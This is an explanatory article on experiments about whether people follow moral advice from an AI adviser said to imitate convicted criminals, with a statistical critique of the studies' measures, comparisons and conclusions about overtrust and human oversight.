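# Do people follow AI advice after being told its training data is bad? Experiments on moral decisions

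## What do these experiments measure?

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it (Baines et al., 2024). In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) name recruitment, lending and criminal sentencing among the areas where such systems are used. Many of these systems learn what to recommend from examples, called training data, and faults in the examples tend to reappear in the advice. Knowing where the examples came from therefore helps a person judge how far to follow the advice. To test whether people use that knowledge, researchers give participants a decision, a recommendation and a data disclosure, which is a statement about where the training data came from or what is wrong with it. In the best-known experiment, the adviser was an algorithm that supposedly imitated convicted criminals.

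Whether people still follow the advice matters for human oversight, in which a person checks a system's output and can overrule it. Krügel and colleagues point out that the case for human oversight assumes users will examine the advice and take over when they see a warning sign. A plain statement that the training data are bad is about as clear a warning as users can get.

### How a system takes over the faults of its data

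A hypothetical firm has 5,000 old job applications, each marked "hire" or "reject" by a manager, and wants software that recommends whom to hire. The software finds features that went together with "hire" in the old files and scores new applicants by those features. The managers habitually rejected people who had taken a few years off to raise children. Nobody writes that habit into the program, but employment gaps go with rejection in the files, so the software marks down new applicants who have them. It has learned to predict what those managers would have decided rather than who would do the job well.

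Checking the software against more of the old files would not expose the problem, because the same managers decided those cases too. Reading the program doesn't help much either because, as Krügel and colleagues note, learning systems develop their own rules that a human cannot meaningfully interpret. The training data get so much attention partly because they are among the few things about such a system that an ordinary user could understand.

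An experimenter can raise quite different doubts about those data, and they do not all call for the same reaction.

Training data can be bad because unsuitable people supplied the labels, meaning the answers attached to the examples (here, the verdicts). The system learns to reproduce those people's judgments, and more examples from them only make it do so more closely. How much to discount the advice still depends on whether those people judge this particular question badly. A manager who favoured his relatives may have assessed strangers well. A user who knows which way the labels are biased can also correct for it, by giving little weight to a recommendation to hire the manager's cousin but considerable weight to a recommendation against hiring the cousin.

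The verdicts in an unrepresentative sample may all be sound. But if 4,800 of the 5,000 applicants were men, the software has had little chance to learn what distinguishes a good female applicant from a poor one. Its advice may be good for most applicants and unreliable for some, so how much to discount it depends on the applicant. Ignoring the software altogether would mean losing good advice about the men.

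Errors in the data may matter less than they seem to. If a clerk mistypes one verdict in twenty at random, the mistakes obscure the patterns without skewing them in any direction, and a large set of files can make up for much of this. But errors that cluster in one group of applicants work like a bias.

Training data can also be complete, correct and honestly judged but come from a different population, such as sales staff in another country. Whether the advice still applies depends on whether the same things predict success in both populations. A local recruiter may know more about that than the developer does.

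Finally, people may learn only that nothing is known about an AI adviser's training data. Such an adviser is an opaque algorithm. Its users have no evidence of a defect and can rely only on their general opinion of such systems. An outsider can't easily say how much less they should trust the advice because of that opinion. Of all these doubts, this one gives the weakest grounds for calling someone careless for following the advice.

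The disclosures in these experiments all describe the system's training data, whereas a warning that an adviser is wrong in three cases out of ten, or that it treats women unfairly, describes its output. This matters for interpreting the experiments because participants who are told about the data must work out for themselves what that implies for the advice. They may accept that the data are bad without concluding that a particular recommendation may be bad.

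### The basic design

Most of the moral experiments use a vignette, a short written scenario in which the participant imagines making a decision. In one vignette by Krügel and colleagues, the participant imagines being a recruiter who must choose between a friend and a stranger she considers better suited to the job. An adviser tells her either that hiring the friend is acceptable or that it is not. The participant then rates from 0 to 100 how much they agree that they would hire the stranger.

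The experimenter varies the direction of the advice and the description of the adviser. Software randomly assigns each participant a direction, and ideally a description too, so that the groups differ only by chance and by what they read. The effect of advice is the difference in average judgement between people advised one way and people advised the other. If the advice affects no one, the two averages should be about equal.

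The following numbers are invented. They show average agreement with hiring the stranger.

| Description of the adviser | Advice for the stranger | Advice for the friend | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, sound data | 72 | 56 | 16 |
| AI adviser, suspect data | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| Human adviser, suspect record | 65 | 62 | 3 |

The effect of advice in the top row is 72 − 56 = 16 points. In this made-up example, disclosing the bad training data reduced the effect of the adviser's advice to 12 points, a drop of 16 − 12 = 4. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. The same comparison between the two suspect advisers gives 12 − 3 = 9, so the machine moved people 9 points more than the human with a comparable flaw.

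The effect of advice is the difference between the two averages. If participants who read about suspect data had averaged 62 and 46, both figures would be ten points lower than in the top row. The description would have changed their judgments, perhaps by making them feel warmer towards the friend. But the effect of advice would still be 16, so they would have followed the adviser exactly as much as participants in the top row did.

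Interactions are also harder to measure precisely than single effects, because they are calculated from four noisy averages instead of two. With 150 people in each group and answers that typically vary by 30 points around the average (again invented, but plausible), the usual 95% margin of error is about ±7 points for a single effect and nearly ±10 for an interaction. The 4-point difference above would then be consistent with a true difference of zero or of 13 points. A study of this size can therefore provide convincing evidence that advice had an effect without showing whether the disclosure weakened it.

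Each participant in this design answers once, after receiving the advice. Because there is no record of what each participant would have thought without it, experimenters can tell that the advice influenced the group but not which participants it influenced.

### Two measures that follow individuals

Experiments on factual questions usually ask twice. The participant gives an initial estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final one. Researchers then compute the weight of advice:

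weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. The weight someone gave the advice is how far they moved toward it, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it outright. Someone who moved from 143 to 153 pounds went half the way, so they gave it a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they believed it came from other people.

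The measure is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had to drop 116 of 2,610 answers for this reason. Their student participants estimated how much of a news article a human had written, and gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and fellow students' advice a weight of 0.326. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice. Fu and Hanaki kept negative values, while Logg and colleagues set them to zero, so averages from different studies are not strictly comparable.

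When people choose between options, researchers can use the switch rate, which is the share of people who change their answer among those the adviser disagrees with. Suppose 200 people choose, the adviser disagrees with 80 of them, and 20 of those 80 change their answer (invented numbers again). The switch rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The share of all participants who end up agreeing with the adviser is much higher, at 140 out of 200, or 70%, but 120 of those people agreed before hearing any advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, of the common measures, only the weight of advice can be used for numerical estimates.

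There is good evidence that people generally respond to signs of an adviser's quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave advice was information suggesting how good it was. Telling people that an AI's training data is bad should therefore lower the weight they give its advice, provided they take this as information about its quality.

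### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from two older findings. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a human's forecasts or to those of a more accurate statistical model. People who had seen the model forecast, and make mistakes, chose it less often than people who had not. Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" more broadly to mean giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. Logg and colleagues complained in 2019 that other researchers had stretched the original result, since participants in that study who had seen neither forecaster perform mostly preferred the model. Their own experiments showed the opposite tendency, which they named "algorithm appreciation".

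Whether people show AI appreciation or aversion depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found appreciation (0.27 standard deviations) where people thought the AI was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and aversion (0.50) in all other cases. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts as an example of appreciation and skin cancer diagnosis as an example of aversion. But both terms describe how people respond to AI compared with humans, so someone who always prefers human advice may still ignore what an AI was trained on.

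### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Trust is the belief that an adviser deserves reliance, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the advice, and researchers measure it by looking at people's decisions. Trust and reliance do not always match. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had watched the model reported about equal confidence in the model and the human, but then mostly bet their money on the human. A person may also call an adviser untrustworthy and still be influenced by its advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it.

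Krügel and colleagues measured how advice affects judgements, which is closer to reliance than to the "trust" they write of throughout. It still differs slightly from everyday reliance, because the recruiter and her friend are imaginary and a choice in a vignette has no consequences for the participant.

Overtrust means relying on an adviser more than its quality warrants. Saying that people overtrust an adviser is a much stronger claim than saying they rely on it, because following advice is not in itself a mistake. In the business-school task that Dietvorst and colleagues used, the model's forecasts of student success correlated 0.53 with the real results and the participants' own forecasts only 0.16, so most participants would have done well to follow the model. Even an adviser with known defects can be worth following. If a recruiter picks the better applicant 60% of the time, and faulty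 data have lowered her software's accuracy from 80% to 70%, she still does better by following its advice than by ignoring it, though she should rely on it less than she would have at 80%.

Factual questions have known correct answers, so researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) and reject correct advice (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends keeping such measures separate from counts of agreement and switching, which do not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

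A moral dilemma has no such key. People disagree about whether loyalty to a friend may ever outweigh fairness to a stranger, and Krügel and colleagues remark that it is harder to agree on whether moral advice was wrong than on whether a forecast was. The adviser also has no track record, because a random draw determined what it recommended, so its "quality" exists only in the description that participants read.

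Without knowing the right answer to a dilemma, researchers can only compare how people respond to different descriptions and advisers. If advice has the same effect whether the description of the AI is flattering or damning, people are not using the description. If they also dismiss a human adviser with the same flaw, they are applying two standards. This shows overtrust in the AI only if the standard they apply to the human is correct. The same results could also mean that people are too hard on the human.

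## Do people follow moral advice from an AI said to imitate convicted criminals?

Krügel and colleagues found that people follow moral advice from an AI said to imitate convicted criminals about as much as they follow advice from an impartial human. A convicted criminal who gave the same advice directly had almost no influence. The finding comes from three studies with three algorithmic and two human advisers.

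### Participants and preregistration

The team ran the studies in March 2021 with 2,017 US residents recruited through Prime Panels, a service of the online research platform CloudResearch. Prime Panels members resemble the US population in age, education, religion and politics more closely than workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The experiment lasted about five minutes and paid everyone $1.25, so participants could not earn more by following or ignoring the advice.

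Krügel and colleagues preregistered each study, filing a plan that listed the conditions, the main variables and the analyses they would run. This makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and publish only the one that worked. They planned to have fifty participants in each condition and to exclude anyone who got a comprehension question wrong. About a fifth of participants did, which left 1,593. The team had expected this and recruited extra people to compensate.

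### The dilemma

Participants in the hiring vignette learn only two things about the applicants: the stranger fits the job better, and the recruiter feels obligated to her friend. Krügel and colleagues wrote two more versions with the same conflict between friendship and duty, in case the result depended on something specific to hiring. In the legal version, the participant is a prosecutor who pursues money laundering and must decide which of two suspicious financial firms to raid, one run by a friend and the other by a stranger. In the medical version, the participant compiles the waiting list for donated kidneys and can give the next place to a friend or to a stranger. Software assigned each participant one version at random.

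Krügel and colleagues call it advice to favour the friend when the adviser finds favouring the friend acceptable, and advice to favour the stranger when the adviser finds it unacceptable. These labels are a little too strong. Telling a recruiter that she may hire her friend isn't the same as telling her to do it, and she could fully believe the adviser and still hire the stranger. So scores needn't swing from one end of the scale to the other, even among people who trust the adviser completely.

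Participants also read that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice. The team wanted them to feel advised, not controlled. In a real firm, a recruiter might follow the official software because she would have to justify departing from it. Participants had no such motive if they believed the promise of secrecy.

Participants answered by moving a slider on the 0-to-100 scale, where high scores favour the stranger. The slider started at the midpoint, and participants had to move it before they could continue, although they could move it back. The team also converted the scores into decisions by counting everyone below 50 as choosing the friend.

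Krügel and colleagues estimated the effect of advice with a regression, which here amounts to comparing the average scores of the two advice groups while allowing each version of the dilemma its own baseline. They report how much the score changes when the adviser approves of favouring the friend instead of disapproving. A negative number means that approval pulled people towards the friend, so −12.75 corresponds to an effect of 12.75 points.

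| Adviser | Participants | Change in score when the adviser approves of favouring the friend | Chose the friend after disapproval | Chose the friend after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm modelled on impartial advisers | 323 | −12.75 | 20% | 34% |
| Impartial human | 310 | −16.03 | 23% | 43% |
| Opaque algorithm | 309 | −11.01 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 321 | −17.52 | 15% | 36% |
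| Convicted criminal | 330 | −1.59 | 28% | 27% |

Each change in score has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points, so the convicted criminal is the only adviser whose advice may have had no effect. Individual answers typically varied by about 30 points around the average. The effects of the other four advisers were moderate, at between a third and three fifths of that spread.

### Study 1: an algorithm modelled on impartial advisers

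Krügel and colleagues first tested an algorithm with unobjectionable training data. One group of participants read that the algorithm imitated human decisions based on the moral judgments of impartial advisers in situations like the recruiter's. Other participants read the same vignette with an impartial human in place of the algorithm. The team matched the two descriptions closely so that any difference between the groups would come from the adviser being a machine.

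Participants' average score was about 69 when the algorithm disapproved of favouring the friend and about 56 when it approved. For the impartial human, the averages were about 68 and 52. All four are above the midpoint, so participants on the whole leaned towards the stranger whatever the advice, but they leaned less when it approved of favouring the friend. The advice appeared to matter less in the hiring version than in the other two.

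The human moved people about 3 points more than the algorithm did, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±10 points. Decisions followed the same pattern, with approval raising the share of people who chose the friend by 14 percentage points when it came from the algorithm and by 20 when it came from the human. The team found no statistically significant difference between the two advisers after either verdict, and concluded that their data showed neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation.

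Earlier experiments cited by Krügel and colleagues found that people would rather have humans than machines make moral decisions. But someone who won't let a machine make a decision may still consider its advice. The experiments on advice by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues did not cover moral questions, and Krügel and colleagues present their results as the first evidence that people accept algorithms as moral advisers.

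### Study 2: an opaque algorithm

In the second study, the team changed one detail in the algorithm's description. Participants read that the basis of its advice was unknown, instead of reading that the advice was based on the judgments of impartial advisers.

Krügel and colleagues were interested in trust in an algorithm's integrity, which is separate from trust in its ability. To accept an algorithm's sales forecast, people mostly need to believe that it predicts well, but calls for transparent AI have more to do with integrity. The team quotes a line from IBM's ethics guide, "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". If people treat algorithms this way, the opaque algorithm's advice should have influenced participants less than advice from an algorithm with a known and respectable source, or not at all.

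The study had no version with a human adviser because participants in Study 1 had learned nothing about how the impartial human reached a verdict, so the team had no such information to withhold. They again used the impartial human from Study 1 as the benchmark.

The share choosing the friend rose from 21% to 32% with the opaque algorithm's advice. This 11-point effect is 5 points smaller than the impartial human's, with a margin of error of about ±10 points on the difference. The evidence of an effect on decisions is weaker than for the other two algorithms. If the advice had no effect, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 6 studies out of 100 (p = 0.058), and the usual cut-off is 5. In the kidney version, the advice made hardly any difference to the scores.

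Krügel and colleagues suggest that the missing information may have mattered so little because choosing between a friend and one's duty is unpleasant, and following an adviser makes the choice easier. Participants knew that the algorithm was meant to judge whether favouring a friend was acceptable, and they may have assumed that it was trustworthy. Telling participants explicitly that the data came from a bad source would make that assumption harder to maintain, and the team designed the third study to test this.

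### Study 3: an algorithm modelled on convicted criminals

The team needed a source that participants would distrust on moral questions, so they chose convicted criminals. They also discuss whether a conviction is a good reason for distrust. A conviction points to bad moral judgment only if the court was right and the crime was immoral as well as illegal. Even then, the criminal may have known what was right and done the wrong thing anyway. Such a person would be a poor role model but could still give good moral advice.

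To justify choosing convicted criminals, Krügel and colleagues cite research that links narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy to impaired moral judgment. These traits are particularly pronounced among offenders. They concede that the evidence of impaired judgment is clear for young offenders but more mixed for adults. They also point to discrimination against people with criminal records in education, employment and housing. They argue that someone who distrusts convicts in general will probably distrust their moral judgment too.

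For the experiment, however, what participants think of criminals' judgment matters more than how good that judgment actually is. The team therefore gave some participants a human adviser, a convicted criminal. If these participants ignored the advice, they evidently regarded criminals as a bad source.

Participants ignored the convict's advice. The average score was less than 2 points lower when the convict approved of favouring the friend than when the convict disapproved, and the share choosing the friend was 27% after approval and 28% after disapproval. The algorithm modelled on convicted criminals had an effect of 17.5 points, the largest of the five advisers. Its approval raised the share choosing the friend from 15% to 36%.

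### A worked example

Krügel and colleagues also ran a single regression on all 651 participants in Study 3. It contains four numbers:

- 64.19 is the average score when the convict disapproves of favouring the friend.
- −1.55 is the change when the convict approves instead.
- +7.03 is the change when the disapproval comes from the algorithm and not from the convict.
- −15.89 is the interaction, the further change that applies only when the adviser is the algorithm and it approves.

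Adding up the numbers that apply to each group gives its predicted score.

| Adviser | Disapproves of favouring the friend | Approves of favouring the friend | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted criminal | 64.19 | 64.19 − 1.55 = 62.64 | 1.55 |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 64.19 + 7.03 = 71.22 | 64.19 + 7.03 − 1.55 − 15.89 = 53.78 | 17.44 |

The difference between the two effects is 17.44 − 1.55 = 15.89 points, which is the interaction. Its margin of error is just under ±10 points, so the true difference could plausibly be as small as 6 points or as large as 26, but it is very unlikely to be zero. (The effects differ slightly from those in the first table because the team estimated those separately for each adviser.)

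Participants' predicted scores were 7 points higher when the algorithm disapproved of favouring the friend than when the convict disapproved, and almost 9 points lower when the algorithm approved than when the convict approved. If the convict's advice had little effect on either group, the algorithm's approval made people more willing to favour the friend and its disapproval made them less willing.

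Most participants probably thought choosing the friend was morally worse. Krügel and colleagues had asked them to rate how moral they were compared with other participants, on a scale where 50 meant average. People who rated themselves 10 points higher leaned 3 to 4 points further towards the stranger. The team infers that participants saw choosing the stranger as more moral. So an algorithm that supposedly imitated criminals could make people more willing to do something they thought was morally worse.

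In Study 3, the convict's groups contained more men than the other groups. But the interaction was still −14.18 when the team took account of sex, age, moral self-rating, attitudes to AI and answers to the trolley problem, a standard dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

The team reports that openness to AI played no role in the findings. But their regression tests only whether people who are more open to AI are more inclined to favour strangers, and they aren't. Testing whether they follow an algorithm's advice more closely would require comparing the effect of advice at different levels of openness.

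### What each comparison shows

Both advisers in Study 3 have the same bad source, so comparing them shows whether people treat advice from that source differently when a machine delivers it. Participants disregarded a criminal's moral advice but followed an algorithm that supposedly reproduced criminals' judgments.

Advice from the impartial human had an effect of 16 points, while advice from the convict had an effect of less than 2. Participants therefore paid attention to who was advising them, which rules out the explanation that people in online experiments go along with whatever advice appears on the screen. Krügel and colleagues describe the convict's influence as zero, though more precisely it was too small for them to detect.

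In a regression that combined the criminals-trained algorithm and impartial human groups, the algorithm's effect was 1.7 points larger than the human's, with a margin of error of about ±10 points. The study therefore gives no sign that participants discounted the algorithm relative to a person with no known flaw, although it can't establish that the two were equally influential.

Finding out whether a data disclosure weakens an AI adviser's influence requires comparing the algorithms with one another. Their effects were 12.75 points with impartial data, 11.01 with unknown data and 17.52 with data from criminals. If people discounted bad data, the last figure should have been the smallest, but it was the largest. Krügel and colleagues say the algorithm's influence was "almost the same" under all three descriptions. This is a fair summary of the averages, but they did not test it directly,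 since they compared each algorithm with a human adviser and not with the other algorithms.

The results show what earlier research calls algorithm appreciation only when the human adviser is a criminal. Participants did not give any of the three algorithms significantly more or less weight than an impartial human.

### Participants' views of their own susceptibility

After participants made their decision, the team asked them whether they would have judged differently without the advice, and whether most other participants would have. Depending on the type of adviser and the verdict, 21% to 26% said they would have judged differently, while 51% to 60% said most other participants would have.

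The two sets of answers are inconsistent. If only about a quarter of participants would have judged differently without the advice, more than half of all participants were wrong about the others, but if most would have, many were wrong about themselves.

Krügel and colleagues think people were wrong about themselves. They compare the result with Epley and Dunning (2000), who found that people overestimate how kind and generous they are but judge others fairly accurately. The participants' moral self-ratings fit this pattern, averaging 68 on the scale where 50 meant no more moral than other people.

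The evidence for this reading is less clear than the team suggests. When advice from the algorithm said to be trained on criminals supported favouring the friend, 36% chose the friend, compared with 15% when the advice opposed it. That is a net change of 21 decisions in every 100, compared with 11 for the opaque algorithm. These figures leave out people who changed their score without crossing the midpoint, so the advice may have influenced many more. But if a "different judgment" means a different decision, a quarter looks like a reasonable estimate and "most" looks too high.

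The similarity of the answers across conditions may be better evidence that people misjudge their own susceptibility. About three quarters of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, and Krügel and colleagues report only small differences between the groups. But advice from the algorithm said to imitate criminals had a considerable effect, while the convict's advice had almost none. If participants could tell when advice had influenced them, these two groups should have answered quite differently. They may have been describing how independent they think they are in general.

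Uhl was still stressing this problem in May 2026, in Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Studie Vertrauen & KI*. He described people who consult chatbots on moral questions and afterwards believe they would have reached the same result without help. He considers their failure to notice the influence a problem in itself, because he wants people to keep responsibility for their own decisions.

### Overtrust, oversight and digital literacy

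Krügel and colleagues interpret their findings as overtrust, because people accepted advice from an algorithm even when they had a reason to distrust it. Many ethics guidelines are instead based on the assumption that people will distrust AI unless it proves trustworthy, and that this distrust could keep them from using it. The team still thinks AI ought to be transparent and trustworthy, but argues that people may rely on a system that is neither.

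How serious the overtrust is depends on how bad the source was. In the talk abstract *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Krügel writes that participants ignored information that "clearly disqualifies the advisor" when the adviser was an algorithm. The published article is more cautious, acknowledging that a criminal may know perfectly well what is right. The experiment did not measure whether criminals give worse advice about friends and strangers, so participants may have judged the convict too harshly.

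The team also doubts that human oversight offers much protection, because the overseer may follow flawed advice despite a warning about the training data. In their seminar slides, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) call the human overseer "a placebo rather than a panacea" and add that "it's mostly AI that makes the decision".

That last claim goes further than the data. When the algorithm said to imitate criminals approved of favouring the friend, 64% of participants still chose the stranger. The article itself says that participants did not slavishly follow the advice. An average shift of 17 points could still do a lot of harm if thousands of recruiters used the same flawed system, because it would push them all in the same direction, whereas thousands of different human advisers would not all share one flaw.

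Krügel and colleagues propose digital literacy as a remedy, meaning training people to use algorithms responsibly. Participants in Study 3 had information about the training data but apparently made little use of it, so the team concludes that disclosure alone is not enough. They would rather educate users in advance than wait for them to discover an algorithm's errors by experience, and they don't expect regulation alone to make every AI adviser trustworthy. None of the three studies tested whether this training works.

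The team later tested advice from ChatGPT, first in an experiment with 767 participants, described in bidt's *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, and then in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025). In the later experiment, people accepted advice without reasons as readily as advice with reasons, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl now suggest that people may need ethical as well as digital literacy, because knowing more about chatbots wouldn't help someone who welcomes any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

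## How much does the criminals-trained algorithm study prove?

Study 3 gives good evidence that people will follow an algorithm modelled on criminals even though they would ignore a criminal. Krügel and colleagues also conclude that people care little about an algorithm's training data, but the evidence for that is weaker because the team never compared good and bad training data within one experiment.

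### The convict and the algorithm

In Study 3, software randomly assigned each participant a version of the dilemma and a verdict, but not an adviser. The team ran all the algorithm conditions first, then recruited different people for the convict conditions. Randomisation therefore supports the estimated effect of each adviser's advice, but the 15.89-point gap between the two effects could partly reflect differences between the people who signed up for each run.

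The two runs attracted different proportions of men and women. Men made up 60% and 67% of the two groups in the convict run, but 46% and 35% of those in the algorithm run, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The runs did not differ significantly in age, moral self-rating or attitudes to AI. When the team controlled for all these factors, including gender, the gap shrank only to 14.18 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 24.

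That regression adjusts for men leaning further towards the friend than women did (by 6.65 points), but it assumes that advice moves both sexes equally. If men tend to ignore advice, a group with more men would look unresponsive whoever advised it. About 63% of the convict's participants were men, compared with 40% of the algorithm's. For that difference of 23 percentage points to produce the whole 15.89-point gap, women's response to advice would have to exceed men's by 15.89 / 0.23 = 69 points on a 100-point scale. No adviser in any of the studies had an average effect above 18 points, so sex is not the explanation.

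The runs could still have differed in some way that nobody measured. CloudResearch kept people from taking part twice, so later runs drew on people who had not signed up earlier. But this would explain the result only if the later recruits almost completely ignored any adviser.

The comparison between the convict and the impartial human has the same weakness, since those two advisers appeared in different studies. Their effects differ by 14.4 points, with an interval of about 4 to 25. (The article prints the standard error of the impartial human's effect as 3.75 in one table and 3.57 in another, apparently a slip. The interval is much the same either way.)

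A more serious problem is that the gap may not be due to the algorithm being a machine. The convict gives his own opinion and might have a motive to mislead, whereas the algorithm passes on a pattern drawn from many criminals. Testing whether being a machine made the difference would have required a human who also relays criminals' judgments, such as a consultant who surveys prisoners and reports what they consider acceptable. If people followed the consultant too, the finding would be about second-hand advice rather than AI.

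### Good data against bad data

In their 2023 slides, Ostermaier and colleagues write that "Transparency doesn't reduce trust", even when it shows that an AI is unworthy of trust. The obvious test is to randomly assign participants to be told either that the algorithm imitates impartial advisers or that it imitates criminals. Instead, the team used these two descriptions in separate studies.

Comparing them across studies is still reasonable because the vignettes matched except for the description of the algorithm, and the team recruited from the same panel in the same month. The two sets of participants also seem similar, with 39% and 40% men and average ages of 42 and 45.

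The article does not contain this comparison, but its standard errors, which measure how far each estimate is likely to be off by chance, are enough for a reader to calculate it:

difference = 17.52 − 12.75 = 4.77 points

standard error = √(3.52² + 3.29²) = 4.82

95% interval = 4.77 ± 1.96 × 4.82, or −4.7 to 14.2

The algorithm's effect was 4.8 points larger with criminals' data than with impartial data, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4.7 points smaller to 14.2 points larger. Because 4.7 points is a little over a third of the impartial algorithm's effect, participants may have discounted the criminals' data by about that much without the studies detecting it.

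The interval around the criminals-trained algorithm's effect runs from 11 to 24 points, so participants clearly did not ignore its advice or discount it as much as they did the convict's. There is also no sign of a smaller discount, since in a standard test the effects of the three algorithms vary no more than expected by chance (p ≈ 0.37).

Detecting a moderate discount would take a much larger experiment. The two algorithm groups had 644 participants in total. Researchers would need about 6,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a discount of one third, and about 2,900 to have the same chance of detecting a discount of one half.

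The opaque algorithm's effect was 1.7 points smaller than the impartial one's, with an interval from 8 points larger to almost 12 points smaller. Study 2 therefore provides little evidence on whether people mind knowing nothing about the training data.

### Equality with the impartial human

The team also compared each algorithm with the impartial human and found no significant difference. This means that the confidence interval for each difference includes zero, but the data are also compatible with the other values in that interval.

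| Algorithm | How much weaker than the impartial human | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on impartial advisers | 3.39 points | 5.13 | −6.7 to 13.4 |
| Opaque | 5.07 points | 5.17 | −5.1 to 15.2 |
| Modelled on convicted criminals | −1.73 points | 4.98 | −11.5 to 8.0 |

Negative numbers mean that the algorithm had a larger effect than the human. The impartial human moved people by 16 points, so if the criminals-trained algorithm fell short by 8, it would have had only half the human's influence. The opaque algorithm could have fallen short by nearly all 16 points, although its own effect, estimated separately, was probably at least 4 points.

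To show that two effects are equal, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the largest difference that would be negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit were 5 points, all three comparisons would fail the test. When reporting Study 1, Krügel and colleagues are careful to say only that their results do not reject the hypothesis of equal effects. The wording in the slides, "Influence doesn't differ", is stronger.

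The three comparisons all use the same 310 people as the human benchmark, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. If those people happened to respond unusually strongly to advice, all three algorithms would seem less influential by comparison than they really are.

None of this weakens the team's practical concern much, because a recruiter who gives a badly trained algorithm half the weight she would give an impartial colleague is still influenced by it.

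### Whether participants took in the description

Participants answered the comprehension question after making their decision, and 424 were excluded for failing it. This can undo randomisation, because if one version of the vignette confuses more people than another, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. There is little sign that this happened. For the criminals-trained algorithm, for example, 159 participants who read its approval and 162 who read its disapproval remained after the exclusions.

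The bigger problem is that the comprehension question probably didn't ask what the algorithm had learned from. Krügel and colleagues changed only the screen with the dilemma on it, so the same question had to suit everyone, including people with a human adviser. Participants who passed had evidently read the vignette with some care, but they may have missed the words about criminals.

The study badly needed a manipulation check, a question that required participants to recall where the algorithm's advice came from or to rate criminals as a source. The later screens had no such question and covered only the influence of the advice, the participant's own morality, the trolley problem, attitudes to AI and personal details.

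The convict's results are a partial substitute. His advice had almost no effect, so people apparently noticed the words "convicted criminal" when they described a person. Those words are easier to miss in the algorithm's description, where the criminals are only the people whose judgments the algorithm imitates. A hurried reader might remember only that an algorithm gave advice.

But inattention can't explain everything. Suppose that everyone who noticed the algorithm was trained on criminals ignored its advice, and that the advice had the same 12.75-point effect on everyone else as the impartial algorithm's did. For the average effect to reach even 11 points, the bottom of the plausible range, almost nine in ten participants would have to have missed the description. That seems unlikely, since they had just passed a comprehension question. It's more plausible that some people missed the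 description and others noticed it but discounted the advice only a little. Overlooked and disregarded warnings are equally useless for human oversight, but they need different remedies.

### Are convicts' judgments bad data?

For the experiment to test whether people ignore bad training data, criminals' moral judgments must be bad data, or participants must at least have thought they were. The team defends its choice of criminals on both grounds.

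In the research the team cites on actual judgment, psychopaths care less about fairness and other people's suffering, and have fewer reservations about inflicting harm. Such traits are more common among offenders, but that doesn't mean most offenders have them. The vignette also doesn't mention what the convicts had done, so they could be tax evaders or violent robbers. And a willingness to inflict harm is quite different from a view about whether a recruiter may hire her friend. The team cites no study of whether offenders judge favouritism differently from other people.

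Even if they do, ignoring them might not be the right response. Suppose a participant thinks criminals are lenient and sees a 50% chance that hiring the friend is acceptable. She expects criminals to approve 95% of the time when it is acceptable and 80% of the time when it isn't (both numbers are invented). If the algorithm approves, the probability that hiring the friend is acceptable rises to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%. If it disapproves, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. Because lenient judges rarely object, she should pay attention to the algorithm's disapproval and nearly ignore its approval.

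Participants don't seem to have reasoned like this. The study had no group without advice, but the groups advised by the convict can serve as a rough baseline, since his advice had so little effect. Their scores averaged about 64. Scores were 8 points higher than that when the algorithm disapproved and 10 points lower when it approved. The convict's disapproval should have swayed anyone who thought criminals were lenient, but it had no visible effect, so participants apparently dismissed his advice altogether.

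This fits the team's other defence, that people who distrust convicts will also distrust their moral judgment, without separating it from their behaviour. But people can dismiss a convict without thinking that convicts' judgments make bad data. The team concedes that the discrimination it cites in support probably comes from fear of further immoral behaviour. A landlord who turns away an ex-prisoner, for example, is worried about the flat, not the man's views on friendship. Participants may have suspected the convict's motives, or disliked taking moral advice from him, while assuming that criminals think about friends and jobs much as other people do. If so, they could follow the algorithm without contradicting themselves.

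The team could have asked participants how good they thought criminals' judgment was on this question. Without their answers, we can't tell whether participants followed the algorithm despite knowing its data were bad. The study shows only that people treat a criminal and an algorithm modelled on criminals very differently.

### Three imaginary dilemmas in 2021

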